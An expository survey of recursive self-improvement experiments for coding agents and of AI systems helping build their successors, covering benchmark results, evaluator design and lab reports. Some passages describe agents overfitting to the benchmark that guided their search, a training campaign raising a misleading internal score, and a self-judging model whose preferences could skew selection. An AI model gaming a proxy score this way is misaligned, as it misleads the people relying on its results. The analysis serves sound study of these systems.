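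In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran the Darwin machine as a baseline for their own system. The starting agent had one tool for running commands and another for handling files, which could change an existing file only by rewriting all of it. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and was scored on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that tests changes to real software projects. The starting agent solved 60.0 percent of the tasks. After about 800 task runs, the evolved agents solved an average of 86.7 percent across three repetitions. In a single run with Qwen-3.7-Plus, the score rose from 33.3 to 50.0 percent.

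However, the same 60 tasks were used both to guide the search and to measure its success. Ren and colleagues also tested the evolved DeepSeek agents on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses reported problems in Python projects, and 50 from Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. On both, the agents scored about one point lower than the starting agent. Each task is worth two points, so that drop is too small to be meaningful, but a general improvement close to 27 points would have been obvious. Most of the gain was therefore probably specific to the original 60 tasks. The Qwen agent kept slightly more of its gain, improving by six points on SWE-bench Verified and not at all on Polyglot.

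### Selecting agents for their descendants

An agent that is good at coding tasks may still be poor at producing better agents. The Huxley Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin machine, therefore chooses parents according to how their descendants perform. For each agent it counts the successes $n_s$ and failures $n_f$ of that agent and all its descendants. It then draws a random number for each agent from a distribution with the average

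$$\frac{1 + n_s}{2 + n_s + n_f},$$

and the agent with the highest number becomes the next parent. The random draw gives agents with few results a chance.

Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks, but its descendants have solved only 10 of 40. Agent B has solved 5 of 10, and its descendants have solved 30 of 40. A is the better agent by its own results, but the formula gives A an average of 17/52, or about 0.33, and B an average of 36/52, or about 0.69, so B is much more likely to become the parent. The loop now uses two running totals to favour agents that lead to good successors, and the agents don't need to care about their successors for this to work.

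Liu and colleagues kept this way of choosing parents in their Mendel Gödel Machine but changed the evidence the parent receives when it edits itself. A single failure can have many possible causes, and comparing it with another failure can narrow them down. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on five features of the scaffold, any of which could be at fault. If it also fails a second task that depends on only two of those features, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in one of those two.

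The Mendel machine makes two comparisons of this kind. It can show an agent its own records on two different tasks, or show it how another branch of the family tree handled the same task. In the second case, the agent has to work out what the other branch did differently and write its own version rather than copy the code. Both comparisons reuse records already in the archive, so they need no further test runs.

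With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of 200 task runs, the Huxley machine raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8 to 77.9 percent, and the Mendel machine raised it from the same start to 93.2 percent. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, both machines started at 68.3 percent. Huxley reached 73.3 percent and Mendel reached 78.3 percent.

Liu and colleagues also removed the comparisons one at a time. The Polyglot score fell to 79.7 percent without the comparison between tasks and to 74.6 percent without the comparison between branches. Both comparisons seem to help, but the Huxley machine, which makes neither, scored higher than 74.6 percent. Cost limited how many runs they could repeat, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

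The evolved scaffolds also worked with a different benchmark or model from the one used to develop them. The scaffold from the Polyglot run raised the score on a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks from 16.7 to 26.7 percent, whereas the Huxley machine's scaffold lowered it to 13.3 percent. Liu and colleagues then connected the scaffold that Qwen had written for SWE-bench Verified to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 45.0 percent of the tasks with the starting scaffold and 75.0 percent with the evolved one.

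DeepSeek-V4-Pro benefited from the new code even though it had no part in rewriting it. This bears directly on whether the writer must value the objective, because whatever Qwen's attitude to the work had been, the improvement was in files that a different model could use.

### Replacing the score with a comparison of code

In all of these systems, ordinary software counts the successes on tasks that people chose, and the model writing the code does not control the count. If self-improvement depends on this external scoring, a model that does not value the objective can improve itself only on tasks for which someone has already built a good test.

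Ren and colleagues' own system, which they call ELITE, tries to do without such a test. No agent attempts a benchmark task until the process is over. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the source code of the current agent and lists seven specific weaknesses, with a remedy for each.
2. Seven separate attempts each start from the same agent and put one remedy into code.
3. Scripts check that each new version runs, loads its tools and changes only the files it is allowed to change.
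4. The model compares the versions that pass, decides which remedies fit together, and writes one new agent that combines them.
5. Stricter scripts try out the new agent's basic operations, such as calling a tool and receiving the reply. If it fails, the old agent stays.

In one run, the agent's tool for running commands had two faults. It didn't report whether a command had failed, and it could hang when a command produced a lot of text. One version fixed the reporting but still hung, while another read all the text but still didn't report failures. A version that combined the two fixes returned all 100,000 lines of a trial command's output and the correct failure code. Both a programmer and the model could recognise these faults by reading the code, without any coding benchmark.

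The averages below come from three runs of each system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley machines used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search.

| System | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) | Task runs during the search | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | | |
| Darwin machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 810 | 43 |
| Huxley machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 800 | 16 |
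| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 0 | 5 |

ELITE came close to the other two on the benchmark they had trained against and did better on the benchmarks that none of them had used. Ren and colleagues also tested a version that made the same seven attempts but kept the one that scored best on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. In a single run, it reached 91.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro, the highest figure in their study, but only 70.0 and 62.0 percent on the other two benchmarks. Optimizing the loop for a score improves it at what the score measures, but some of that improvement does not transfer to other tasks.

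The "evaluation-free" method still has an evaluator outside the writer, because the scripts in steps 3 and 5 check whether an agent functions, though not how well it solves problems. When Ren and colleagues removed these scripts, the average result on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4 percent, slightly below the starting agent, and the results on the other benchmarks fell to 51.3 and 45.3 percent. Since each new agent writes the next one, a version with a broken tool can damage every later version. The model could choose well enough between working designs, but it did not reliably notice when a design didn't work.

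ELITE also gave the model a human-written objective, in prompts that call for a more capable general coding agent and forbid tricks aimed at particular benchmarks. Recognising better code is different from wanting it, but ELITE relied on the model to recognise better code, where the other systems had used a test.

It is less clear how much of this was recursive. In the DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues examined in detail, only five of the ten rounds produced an accepted agent. The original agent wrote the first accepted update, which raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 percent. Later updates added a net five points, although the score fell twice. The improved agents therefore contributed less than a fifth of the total gain, perhaps because the starting agent had obvious faults that one good revision could remove.

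A run with Claude Opus 5.5 and an established scaffold, mini-swe-agent, went differently. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7 to 73.3 percent with the first accepted update, to 80.0 percent by the third and 83.3 percent by the sixth. Most of the gain came after the first update, which may be because the improved agents wrote better updates or because the process had more attempts. Comparing updates written by an improved agent with updates written by the original would separate these explanations.

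### A model that judges its own work

*Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of that kind. Unlike the other systems, the one in this paper changes the model's weights as well as the text around it. It is meant for open-ended research tasks, such as testing a trading strategy and writing a report, for which no automatic test can settle whether the work is good.

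One model, Qwen3.6-27B, takes every role. It follows a *workflow*, a text that divides a task among several copies of the model and specifies the order in which they work and what each must report. The model compares the result with the best earlier result, and if it prefers the new one, the new workflow replaces the previous best. It then proposes another workflow based on its own criticism. When this search ends, the model makes 18 attempts at each task with the best workflow and ranks them in a tournament. The researchers fine-tune the model on the 15 that it ranked highest, leaving the workflow out of the prompt so that the model learns to work that way without it. The fine-tuned model then repeats the cycle.

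The model's own preference between two pieces of work therefore replaces the score. Lee and colleagues compared these preferences with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which played no part in the loop. The original model agreed with them 73 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 91 percent after one cycle of training and 93 percent after two, although the training examples contained only attempts at the tasks, not examples of judging.

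A judge that is often wrong can still guide a search, as long as good proposals are common. Let $b$ be the share of proposals that are real improvements, and let $a$ be the probability that the judge is right about any proposal. The share of accepted proposals that are real improvements is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}.$$

If half of the proposals are improvements and a judge is right 73 percent of the time, 73 percent of the changes it accepts are improvements. If only one proposal in ten is an improvement, that share drops to about 23 percent, and most of the accepted changes do harm. Even with a judge that is right 93 percent of the time, the share would then be only about 60 percent. Easy improvements tend to run out first, so a loop that judges itself probably needs its judgement to improve just to keep going. Agreement with two other language models is also an imperfect measure of being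 right, since all three may make the same mistakes.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the model had become better at rewriting workflows by giving the original model both its own workflows and those written by the once-trained model. It did better work with the once-trained model's workflows in 64 percent of comparisons. Because the same model carried out the work in both cases, the advantage came from how the workflows were written. This is good evidence that one round of improvement made the model better at producing further improvements, although the test covers one cycle and 12 tasks and relies on the judgement of other models.

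These results suggest that the evaluator does not have to be a separate system with its own measure of success. But the writer's preferences matter more when it is also the evaluator. A model can influence a software count of passed tests only through what it proposes, but if it also picks the winner, any preferences it has affect that choice too. A model that liked long reports might select workflows that produce them, then learn from its own selections to write even longer ones. Indifference is therefore an advantage in an evaluator, provided the model applies the standard in its prompt.

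### What a fixed model limits

Apart from Lee and colleagues' system, all of these loops depend on a model that never changes, so they would face the ceiling that *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* assumes for any fixed model. A simple sum shows how it limits the gains. Let $V$ measure the quality of the agent's work, let $B$ be the ceiling, and let $\eta_t$ be the gain in round $t$. Starting from work $z_0$, the gains must satisfy

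$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V(z_0).$$

If an agent starts at 0.60 and its ceiling is 0.90, its future gains cannot total more than 0.30. At most 15 rounds could each add 0.02 or more, and the gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

The sum limits the total gain but not the order in which gains arrive. In the paper's example, an agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can then check repairs it could not check before, which brings a new group of solutions within reach without changing the weights. An observer might see gains of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, conclude that the process was finished, and then see a gain of 0.12, with the total still below the ceiling. A safety rule that requires reassessment only after training would miss this change.

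Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much a better scaffold can improve a model whose weights are fixed. No agent can solve more than 100 percent of the tasks, so its score must flatten near the top whether or not its weights are fixed. The Mendel machine's 93 percent on Polyglot leaves little room for improvement on that benchmark, but we can't tell from it how much more a better scaffold could improve Qwen's performance on harder tasks.

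In the paper's own experiments, agents revise a piece of code, but their scaffolds stay the same. On 55 reported problems from software projects, the share of tests that a Claude Sonnet model passed rose by an average of 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 in successive rounds. Some of this decline would occur even if the model had not reached a limit, because the easier problems dropped out as the agent solved them. The paper also covers 401 real programming sessions with AI help, in which the amount of changed code usually fell as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools show a similar decline. The pattern is therefore not evidence of a limit in the model, since people also make their big changes first and polish afterwards.

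Comparisons between models are more informative. Ren and colleagues ran ELITE for ten rounds each with Qwen-3.7-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 33.3 to 45.6 percent, still well below the 60.0 percent that DeepSeek achieved with the original scaffold. GPT-3.5's failures with STOP also suggest that results depend on the strength of the model. *Audit the Scaffold* also cites an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This worked better than more structured methods with a strong model but worse with a medium one. A weak model gets less out of any given scaffold and is also worse at writing the next one.

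Running more copies of the model does not necessarily help. A system that only picks the best answer from a group of agents can at most reach the best agent's ceiling. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different problems, but in the paper's test of 30 combined agents based on two Claude models, most of the agents failed on the same 23 of the 55 problems. Lee and colleagues got better results from several copies by having them divide the work and exchange information, which changes the scaffold and can bring new solutions within reach.

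*Audit the Scaffold* proposes but does not run an experiment that would measure the scaffold's effect directly. Researchers would keep one model fixed and give it, in turn, no tools, the ability to run tests, a search tool, and the ability to write and keep its own tools. Each time, they would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If each addition made new tasks solvable, scaffold changes would be extending what the agent can do, but if the totals stayed the same, better scaffolds would only be helping it reach the same solutions sooner. The self-rewriting systems come close to the condition in which the model writes and keeps tools, but their published scores mostly measure one attempt per task and so cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

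Only Lee and colleagues' loop changes the model's weights, so only that loop could raise the limit of the model's own ability. On three new tasks, judges preferred the trained model's work to the original's in 53.9 percent of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9 percent after two. The trained model's score rose from about 29 to 32 percent on ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, but fell from 37.3 to 35.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Scores on both benchmarks typically varied by about two points across each model's three trials, so neither change is firmly established.

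Training also replaced the model that proposed workflows and judged results. The new model, used in the second cycle, was trained on work that the first model had preferred. Lee and colleagues measured how well the new model performed tasks, judged results and rewrote workflows, but not whether its preferences had changed.

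## Evidence from AI used to build the next model

Lee and colleagues' loop trained a model with 27 billion weights over two cycles. Other researchers have automated longer and more expensive training, and the companies that build the most capable models now publish figures on how much of the work their own models do.

Three facts about each case are relevant to whether the AI writing the code has to value its objective: who set the objective, who or what judged the result, and whether the output improved the next round.

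### Reward functions for robots

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the learner's objective. Engineers usually write it by hand, which is hard to do well. For example, a simulated robot rewarded for moving its hand towards a door handle may learn to hold its hand beside the handle and leave the door shut.

Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the job to GPT-4. The model received the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and returned several reward functions as code. Ordinary software trained a controller on each one and measured how well the controller did the task. The best reward function then went back to GPT-4 with a summary of how its separate terms had behaved during training, and GPT-4 used this to write better ones. The search was for

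$$\max_{R} \; F\big(A(R)\big),$$

where $R$ is a reward function, $A(R)$ is the controller that training produces from it, and $F$ is the task score that people chose. The robot's controller never received $F$ as its reward. It learned to pursue $R$, a piece of code from a model that had nothing to gain from a robot that could open doors.

The rewards that GPT-4 wrote matched or beat those of human experts on every task in the Isaac group and on 15 of 20 dexterity tasks. Most of them correlated only weakly with the human rewards, so GPT-4 was not simply reproducing what an engineer would have written. GPT-3.5's rewards did worse but still matched or beat the human ones on most Isaac tasks, even though GPT-3.5 had made STOP's improver worse. This difference may arise because a bad reward function wastes only one training run, while a bad improver damages every later round.

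People therefore set the final objective, software evaluated the results, and GPT-4 used each round of rewards to help write the next. But the trained controllers wrote no code, and GPT-4 itself did not change.

Later robot systems put more of the improvement procedure into code that a model can change. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes ENPIRE, in which a model can also change training and algorithm code, and ASPIRE, which uses procedures for diagnosing failures and deciding what to add to a library of skills. The paper counts a change as an improvement to the improver only if the system keeps it and uses it in later rounds. Of the evaluation methods it examined for seven systems, five could not establish that gains extended beyond the task on which the system improved.

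*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports results for Hyperagents, a system in which a *meta agent* changes an agent and can also rewrite itself. On designing rewards for a four-legged robot, the system scored 0.372 when the meta agent improved itself and 0.213 in the comparison, with five runs of each. Researchers then froze the evolved version and gave it an unrelated task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. It produced an improvement of 0.630, while the original agent produced none. This is some of the best evidence that a loop can learn to improve things in general, though the gains were in the scaffold.

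One round of improvement can help the next by leaving work to build on, even if the improver itself gets no better. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote control programs for simulated robots. One experiment compared three ways of writing the next bowl-stacking program, testing the programs on 45 arrangements of bowls that the agent had not seen. Programs revised from the previous version succeeded on an average of 8.7 more arrangements than programs written from scratch. When the agent also received detailed test results, the advantage was 10.2, so most of the benefit came from keeping the old code. The experiment had only three repetitions, and the paper does not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

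### Faster code for training

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini models to improve programs, brings the loop closer to language models themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of programs under a kind of natural selection, in which a language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the high-scoring ones are used for further changes.

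One of the programs was a kernel for multiplying large matrices, an operation that Gemini's training repeats constantly. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into smaller parts. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this made the kernel 23 percent faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to a circuit in an upcoming version of Google's AI chip, and engineers adopted the change after verification showed that the circuit still worked correctly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that algorithms from the system were in use across critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

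The two percentages show how narrow the target was. If the kernel took up a fraction $f$ of training time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19f.$$

For the saving to equal 1 percent, $f$ must be about 0.05, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5 percent. A 1 percent saving on a very large training run is still worth a lot of money, and it passes from one generation to the next, because a Gemini model helped make Gemini's training cheaper. Whether many such savings would compound is a separate question.

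A person first had to identify the kernel to optimize. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies the instructions, some starting code and the evaluator before the search begins. An evaluator for a kernel is fairly easy to write because it checks that the answers are right, then measures the time.

Writing a good objective is much harder for other problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out what to ask for. Although they understood their problems well and cared about solving them, they had to discover constraints they had not thought to state and try different ways of scoring before the search led to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve did not need to care about the problems, but it depended on what the experts noticed because they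 cared.

In Anthropic's speed-up task, as in the kernel case, people set the objective and software evaluates the outcome. The program Claude speeds up trains a small model rather than the next Claude, so the task measures a skill useful for building successors but doesn't produce one.

### A training campaign that ran for four rounds

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) automated a much larger part of the work. They had a group of agents do the *post-training* of a 30-billion-weight version of NVIDIA's Nemotron language model. Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training on prediction. The agents entered the model in a public competition whose puzzles require finding a hidden rule, such as the rule behind a manipulation of bits or a set of equations.

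People at Amazon first built and checked a complete training setup. In each round, eight coding agents received copies of it. One copy stayed unchanged to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other agents each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data. They edited the code, launched training jobs, repaired failures and recorded the results. Another agent collected the evidence from all eight and looked up the scores on the competition's leaderboard. A meta agent then rewrote the instructions for the next round. No person intervened during the several weeks between the creation of the setup and the final entry.

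| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The setup that people wrote | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Better training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining changes and measuring chance variation | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the internal score, mainly on equation puzzles | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Rebalancing the data to suit the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry had scored 0.87 by 1 June 2026, and the agents' entry was in eighth place out of about 4,000.

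In the third round, the agents found data that raised the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The internal score reached a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. Another agent gave equation puzzles less weight in training, which lowered the internal score on them without lowering the leaderboard score. In response, the meta agent asked the next group for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, and the fourth round produced changes that did both.

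An indifferent writer would probably be bad at this. In the tax example, a programmer who cared only about the marks might not have reported that the program had memorised the answers. Here, a system had been raising a misleading score and then stopped. Shi and colleagues regard the change as discovery because the loop changed what counted as evidence.

The claim looks too strong given their description of the design. The meta agent worked under rules it could read but not edit. Those rules already made the leaderboard authoritative and told the agent to use the gap between the two scores as a signal. People had therefore decided in advance which score to trust if the two conflicted. The agents did useful work in finding that the scores did conflict, and on which puzzles. But a second score and a rule about which one to trust had replaced caring about the real aim.

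The leaderboard is also a proxy, and the campaign had no other measure to check it against. The meta agent consulted it after every round, so the final score of 0.86 was not measured on data kept out of the search. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once, with one model and one competition. They found that chance variation had become a problem by the second round, so the last gain, from 0.85 to 0.86, could be partly luck.

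Only the advice in the agents' instructions passed from one round to the next. The agents that ran the experiments kept no memory between rounds, and every round started from the original setup, not from the previous winner. Shi and colleagues chose this design after a different one failed. In that one, specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work, and small changes accumulated unnoticed. The instructions improved, and they listed dead ends so that later agents would not repeat them. The agents that wrote the code did not improve, and the Nemotron model they trained did no research. The objective stayed the same through four rounds because it was in a file that no agent could edit.

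The same system has also post-trained Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. Shi and colleagues present this only to show that the process runs at that size, because they had no human result to compare it with.

*EvoTrainer* (2026) goes further by letting an automated trainer revise both its training method and the tools it uses to diagnose training problems. On a software engineering test, its model scored 4.39 percentage points higher than one from a training process that human engineers had designed. People still defined the task and the final score. *G-CAST* (2026), a study of shopping assistants whose users keep wanting new things, points out that A-Evolve-Training and similar systems work towards an objective that someone fixed beforehand. If users' needs change, the old training data and the reward can become wrong. A trainer that only raises the given score has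 no reason to check whether that score is still the right one, unless someone makes checking part of its job.

### Models that learn to train models

None of the larger campaigns above made the model that ran the experiments any better at running them. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, tested whether training could make a model better at this work. In November 2026 they published 350 complete records of agents training other models on tasks that included mathematics, code and following instructions. They then trained GLM-5.3, a large language model, on those records and measured whether it got better at training other models.

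They kept a record only if the experiment had worked well enough. If $s_{\text{base}}$ is the score of a model before post-training, $s_{\text{instruct}}$ is that of a reference version which has already had post-training, and $s_{\text{post}}$ is that of the agent's version, the record had to satisfy

$$\frac{s_{\text{post}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{instruct}} - s_{\text{base}}} > 0.5.$$

With a base score of 20 and a reference score of 60, for example, the agent's model had to score above 40.

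A successful experiment can still contain bad decisions. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GLM-5.3 break each record into decisions and judge each one three times, and they used the majority judgement. GLM-5.3 checked whether the agent had read the evidence correctly, made a sensible choice and carried it out properly. Bad decisions stayed in the text so that the model being trained could learn from what followed, but training did not reward it for predicting them.

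PostTrainBench scores an agent by the quality of the model it trains under a limited budget. The original GLM-5.3 scored 36.56 on six of its tasks. Training on whole records of experiments that had already passed an external test raised this to 45.61, and leaving out the decisions the model judged bad raised it to 48.24. The model's judgement of individual decisions accounted for a little under a quarter of the total gain, and imitating the tested experiments accounted for the rest.

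The result answers the third question, since one round of training produced a better trainer. People defined the benchmarks and the threshold, software applied them, and the model refined the selection using its own judgement. The procedure did not require GLM-5.3 to want better models. But Zheng and colleagues measured only one step. They did not have the improved GLM-5.3 produce new records, then train a third version on them and test whether it was better again.

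*Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports a similar approach, in which a model proposes changes in a search for better machine learning programs, and records of the search become its training data. The paper presents this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, which would need a sustained loop.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) requires agents to build the main parts of an AI system using their own approach, rather than configure finished software. It evaluates 11 agents, made from seven models and two scaffolds. Agents based on proprietary models did better on average than those based on open-weight models. Such a benchmark can show that an agent is able to build what a successor needs, but the benchmark's designers still decide what to build and how to score it.

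### Scales of self-improvement

In September 2026, Duan and colleagues in China proposed five levels for classifying such systems in *The last AI built by humans*, a paper that had not been peer reviewed. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that people do most of the development at the lower levels and systems do more of it at the higher ones. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), a system at the first level carries out the work, at the second it also chooses its strategy, and at the third it learns from experience. At the fourth level it adapts during deployment, and at the fifth it passes on its means of improving to its successors.

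Duan and colleagues also distinguish structural from effective recursion. A loop can feed its output back into itself without getting better at improving, so a system's structure alone does not show that it is self-improving.

According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, its robot programs reach the first three levels. A-Evolve-Training seems to reach about the same levels. Its agents carried out the work, chose strategies and kept lessons from earlier rounds, but its rules for improving stayed fixed. Hyperagents arguably reaches the fifth level, since its later versions inherit a meta agent that earlier ones rewrote, though only in a scaffold.

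The levels measure what a system does, and none requires the system to value the result. But at the fifth level, someone has to decide what counts as a better successor, and inheriting a mechanism of improvement does not determine that.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a language model for mathematics and search. Nine core contributors to the project rated how independently AI had worked on 11 kinds of task. At level 4 of their scale, AI plans, carries out and repeats the work within goals and limits that people set. At level 5, it also chooses the research goals. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm were at level 2. No task reached level 5. These ratings are people's impressions of their own project, but the pattern is plausible because AI did best where a goal was already in place.

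### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared projects, in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure does not measure how much that code mattered or who thought of it.

People still have to review that code and decide what the AI should work on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new bottleneck, because Claude produces code faster than engineers can check it. In Der Spiegel (2026), an expert named Yang also says that people have to check the code line by line, since the model too often invents something that doesn't work, and that people decide which part of the code the AI should improve. In his view, a system that truly improved itself would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence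 and would work out the smaller tasks alone.

*RSI Is the New AGI* summarises Anthropic's figures on individual coding problems, which give an idea of how close Claude is to that. A language model sorted the problems into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended, where open-ended problems had neither a clear solution nor clear criteria for success. Claude Code solved just under 80 percent of the trivial ones in September 2025 and about 90 percent in May 2026. The same article reports that Anthropic shipped more than 800 fixes to one of its services in April 2026, which its engineers thought would have taken people four years without AI. This is valuable maintenance work, where everyone agrees that fewer errors are better.

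A newer measure is meant to cover AI research as a whole. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The company counts work at a level it calls AL4, which people still supervise. It also discloses that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was helping to judge how much of the work it had led. A consistent bias in those ratings could make the percentages too high or too low, but it would affect the trend less if the method stayed the same.

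OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI again made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

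Researchers at OpenAI clearly use the agents heavily. Willison (2026) describes a chart from the company's report in which the median researcher's daily cost of AI use rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth paying for, or at least worth trying, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

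Claims about specific contributions are more informative, provided outsiders can check them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the post-training of a smaller model called Luna and saved researchers several weeks. This is very close to an AI building the next model. But they note that the contribution does not appear in the 81-page system card.

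METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how staff used its models. METR considered this weak evidence because the sample was small, the wording was flawed and the questions were coarse, and because its own earlier studies had found that people are poor at estimating AI's effects on their work. It also said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed research up a great deal before it could do all of it. Most scepticism about these figures concerns exaggeration, but companies may also be missing important effects.

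### Research without a score

In every case so far, someone could say in advance what a better result would look like. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research where no one could. They found two groups of researchers with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent received the research question behind each paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

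One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model is suited to. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiments in a general-purpose scaffold.

The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People corrected one fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

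The agents' problems began early. The first agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It had intended to compare three methods, but dropped the other two after seeing some encouraging results from the first. The second agent tried its most ambitious ideas on small datasets, rejected them when they failed, and presented the failures as its main finding. One reviewer objected that a few unsuccessful signals cannot show that no useful signal exists.

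Each agent could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. They responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without revisiting the research design. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

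This is the most direct evidence in the record that an indifferent researcher falls short. Someone who wanted the answer would probably have spent more of the remaining money, or started again after so many rejections from their own reviewer. But there are reasons to doubt that the agents fell short because they didn't care. Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use their remaining budget and told them how long to explore, and the agents drifted from those instructions. A writer that works on request should be able to follow an explicit request to persist even if it doesn't care about the outcome, so the failure looks more like a weakness in long tasks. Ordinary code could supply some of the missing persistence, for example by rejecting a final paper while most of the budget remains.

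Giving the agents good judgement is harder. The AI reviews listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use them to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every draft may reject good papers too. The team disagrees about whether the problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early idea.

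They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. A researcher who badly wants a positive finding has a reason to see one, which a writer with no stake in the research would lack.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold gave similar results, so a fault in the first scaffold is a less likely explanation. The result describes what agents could do in mid-2026, and newer models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended. If most progress comes from raising well-chosen scores, agents that are bad at choosing questions could still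 do most of the labs' work.

### Where human judgement still gives the direction

None of these experiments measured what the models valued, so they cannot show that a model that did not value its objective did the work. They do show that the systems were not built to rely on the models valuing it. The objective was set by a task score, an evaluator or a file of rules, and the models' job was to find changes that did well by that standard. Drexler's account of development as a set of separate jobs fits these experiments better than the picture of one machine rewriting itself.

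There is less evidence on bootstrapping. AlphaEvolve made a small part of Gemini's training faster, A-Evolve-Training improved its instructions, and RSI-Prime produced a better trainer. No one has published a case in which each newly trained model takes over the research and trains a better one, for several generations, without people choosing the targets. Sarma and colleagues noted in October 2026 that multiple laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code. They also concluded that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, and the November papers give no reason to change that conclusion.

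People contribute more to these systems than their working hours suggest. Someone at Google chose a kernel worth speeding up, and someone at Amazon decided that the leaderboard should take priority over the internal score. Each decision took little time compared with the experiments that followed, but without it the agents could have spent weeks on the wrong thing. Turing Post likewise says that choosing worthwhile problems and checking results are the parts that remain difficult, even as cheaper programming makes more experiments worth trying.

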